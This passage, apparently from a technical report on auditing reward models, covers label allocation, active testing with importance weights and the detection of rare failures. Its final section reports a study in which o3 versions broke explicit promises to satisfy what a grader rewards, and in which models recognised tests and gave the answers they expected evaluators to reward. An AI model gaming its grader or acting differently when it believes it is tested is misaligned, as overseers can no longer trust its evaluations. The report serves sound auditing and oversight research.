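The weighted error rate is 2.9%, and about two thirds of the estimated errors are in the unflagged group, which people would not label under uncertainty sampling. But the estimate for that group is based on only one error among 50 labeled outputs. If people had found no errors there, the overall estimate would have been 1.0%, and if they had found two, it would have been 4.8%. A 95% confidence interval for the number of errors in the unflagged group runs from about 5 to about 1,000.

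How the developer divides the labels affects both the number of errors found and the precision of the estimate. If the true error rates are 20% for flagged outputs and 2% for the rest, 300 labels would give these results on average:

| Division of 300 labels | Errors found | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 flagged, 50 unflagged | 51 | 1.9 points |
| Random from all outputs | 9 | 1.0 point |
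| 39 flagged, 261 unflagged | 13 | 0.9 points |

The last row uses Neyman allocation, a standard method from survey statistics. It gives each group labels in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of the errors within it. Here, 87% of the labels go to the unflagged group. The split that finds the most errors gives the least precise estimate of the error rate, so a developer who wants both to repair the reward model and to know its error rate should set aside separate labels for each purpose.

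#### Active testing

In *active testing*, every output has its own chance of selection. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, showed that the ideal chance is proportional to the output's expected error. Nobody knows this in advance, so a second model, called the surrogate, estimates it. Each result then gets an importance weight to correct for how likely its selection was:

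weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

Here N is the number of outputs, M is the number the developer can pay to have labeled, m is the output's place in the labeling order, and q is the chance of selecting it at that step. The weight is 1 if all the remaining outputs are equally likely to be selected. With 10,000 outputs and 300 labels, the first output selected gets a weight of about 0.13 if it was ten times as likely to be selected as it would be under uniform sampling, and about 9.7 if it was a tenth as likely. The average of the weighted errors is an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate.

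The correction works only if every output has some chance of selection, and Kossen and colleagues set a minimum for that chance. Weighting cannot estimate the error rate of pairs that people could never have seen, such as the unanimous pairs that DUO discards.

To estimate a classifier's error as precisely as random selection did, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels on two sets of simple images and about half as many on a harder set. The accuracy of the estimates depended on the surrogate. When Kossen and colleagues relied on one classifier's own uncertainty, the estimates were worse than with random selection. In another test, a classifier was confident about some of its worst mistakes, but an ensemble caught most of them. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, also worked well as a surrogate because it made different mistakes from the network under test.

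A rule that works well for choosing training examples can be a poor way to choose test examples. In these experiments, expected information gain did worse than plain entropy because it avoids noisy examples, even though errors on them still count towards the error rate.

#### Active testing of language models

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* that a seven-billion-parameter surrogate could guide tests of a model ten times its size. Across four text-classification tasks, active testing lowered the estimation error by 32% on average compared with random selection. It failed in one case, on film reviews, because of wrong labels. The researchers inspected the 45 examples with the largest apparent errors and found that 75% were mislabelled. Weighting can magnify such mistakes. In the example above, the estimate rises by 1.9 percentage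 points if a labeller wrongly marks one good unflagged output as an error.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), however, found that importance weights did no better than random selection for models that write full answers, because outputs that the surrogate wrongly rated as safe received very large weights. The paper's alternative resembles the example with flagged and unflagged outputs. A smaller model writes ten answers to each question, and the method sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. It then uses an approximate Neyman allocation to set the number of labels for each group, and samples at random within the group. The method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random selection for the same precision.

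Liu and colleagues used only questions whose answers a program could check. Savings on open-ended writing could be smaller, since people disagree about quality and a surrogate may miss the same errors as the reward model. A developer auditing preference judgements would lose little by starting with a random sample.

### Rare failures

If 1% of outputs are failures, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So if people check 300 random outputs and find no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. But the same sample has only a 26% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26). Such a failure would appear about 2,000 times among the two million responses in one of Ziegler and colleagues' training runs, often enough for training to reinforce it.

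To have a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs in one of every 1,000 outputs, people must label about 3,000 random outputs. At Gleave and Irving's estimate of five minutes per label, that takes 250 hours. For a failure that occurs in one of every 100,000 outputs, it takes about 300,000 labels and 25,000 hours. If labellers wrongly mark 1% of good outputs as failures, 3,000 labels will produce about 30 false alarms and three real failures, so someone has to check the flagged outputs again.

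A selection rule can help a great deal if it flags the right outputs. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 outputs contain a serious failure, and people again check 250 flagged and 50 unflagged outputs. If all 10 failures are in the flagged group, people are almost certain to see at least one. If all 10 are unflagged, the chance falls to about 5%, compared with 26% if people check 300 outputs at random. A developer who doesn't know which case applies should keep a substantial random sample and deliberately search for failures too rare for that sample to catch.

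All these estimates apply only to the version of the policy that wrote the outputs, so a new version needs a new audit.

### When the policy follows its grader

A policy may also change how it uses information about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other said the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

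| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version was much more sensitive to what the documents said about the grader. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, though the trend varied between evaluations.

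This suggests that a policy could use information about what a grader rewards to move towards the grader's errors, without discovering each one by trial and error. Errors would then be most common where the grader's preferences differ from people's. An error might also spread quickly once the policy had this information, leaving less time to catch it with new labels.

The experiment doesn't show where a real reward model's errors will lie, or whether selecting outputs by disagreement or coverage would find them. The invented documents described a grader for programming tasks, and the tests didn't measure whether the model had learned about any real flaw. The results may not apply to conversation or to models with safety training.

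When the grader rewards what people want, a policy that follows the grader writes the same outputs as one that follows people's intentions, so labels on those outputs can't distinguish the two. An audit therefore has to include cases where the grader is wrong. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models recognising a test and choosing the answer they expected evaluators to reward. A developer can reduce this problem by sampling outputs after the policy has written them in ordinary use, so that nothing in the prompt reveals which ones people will check.
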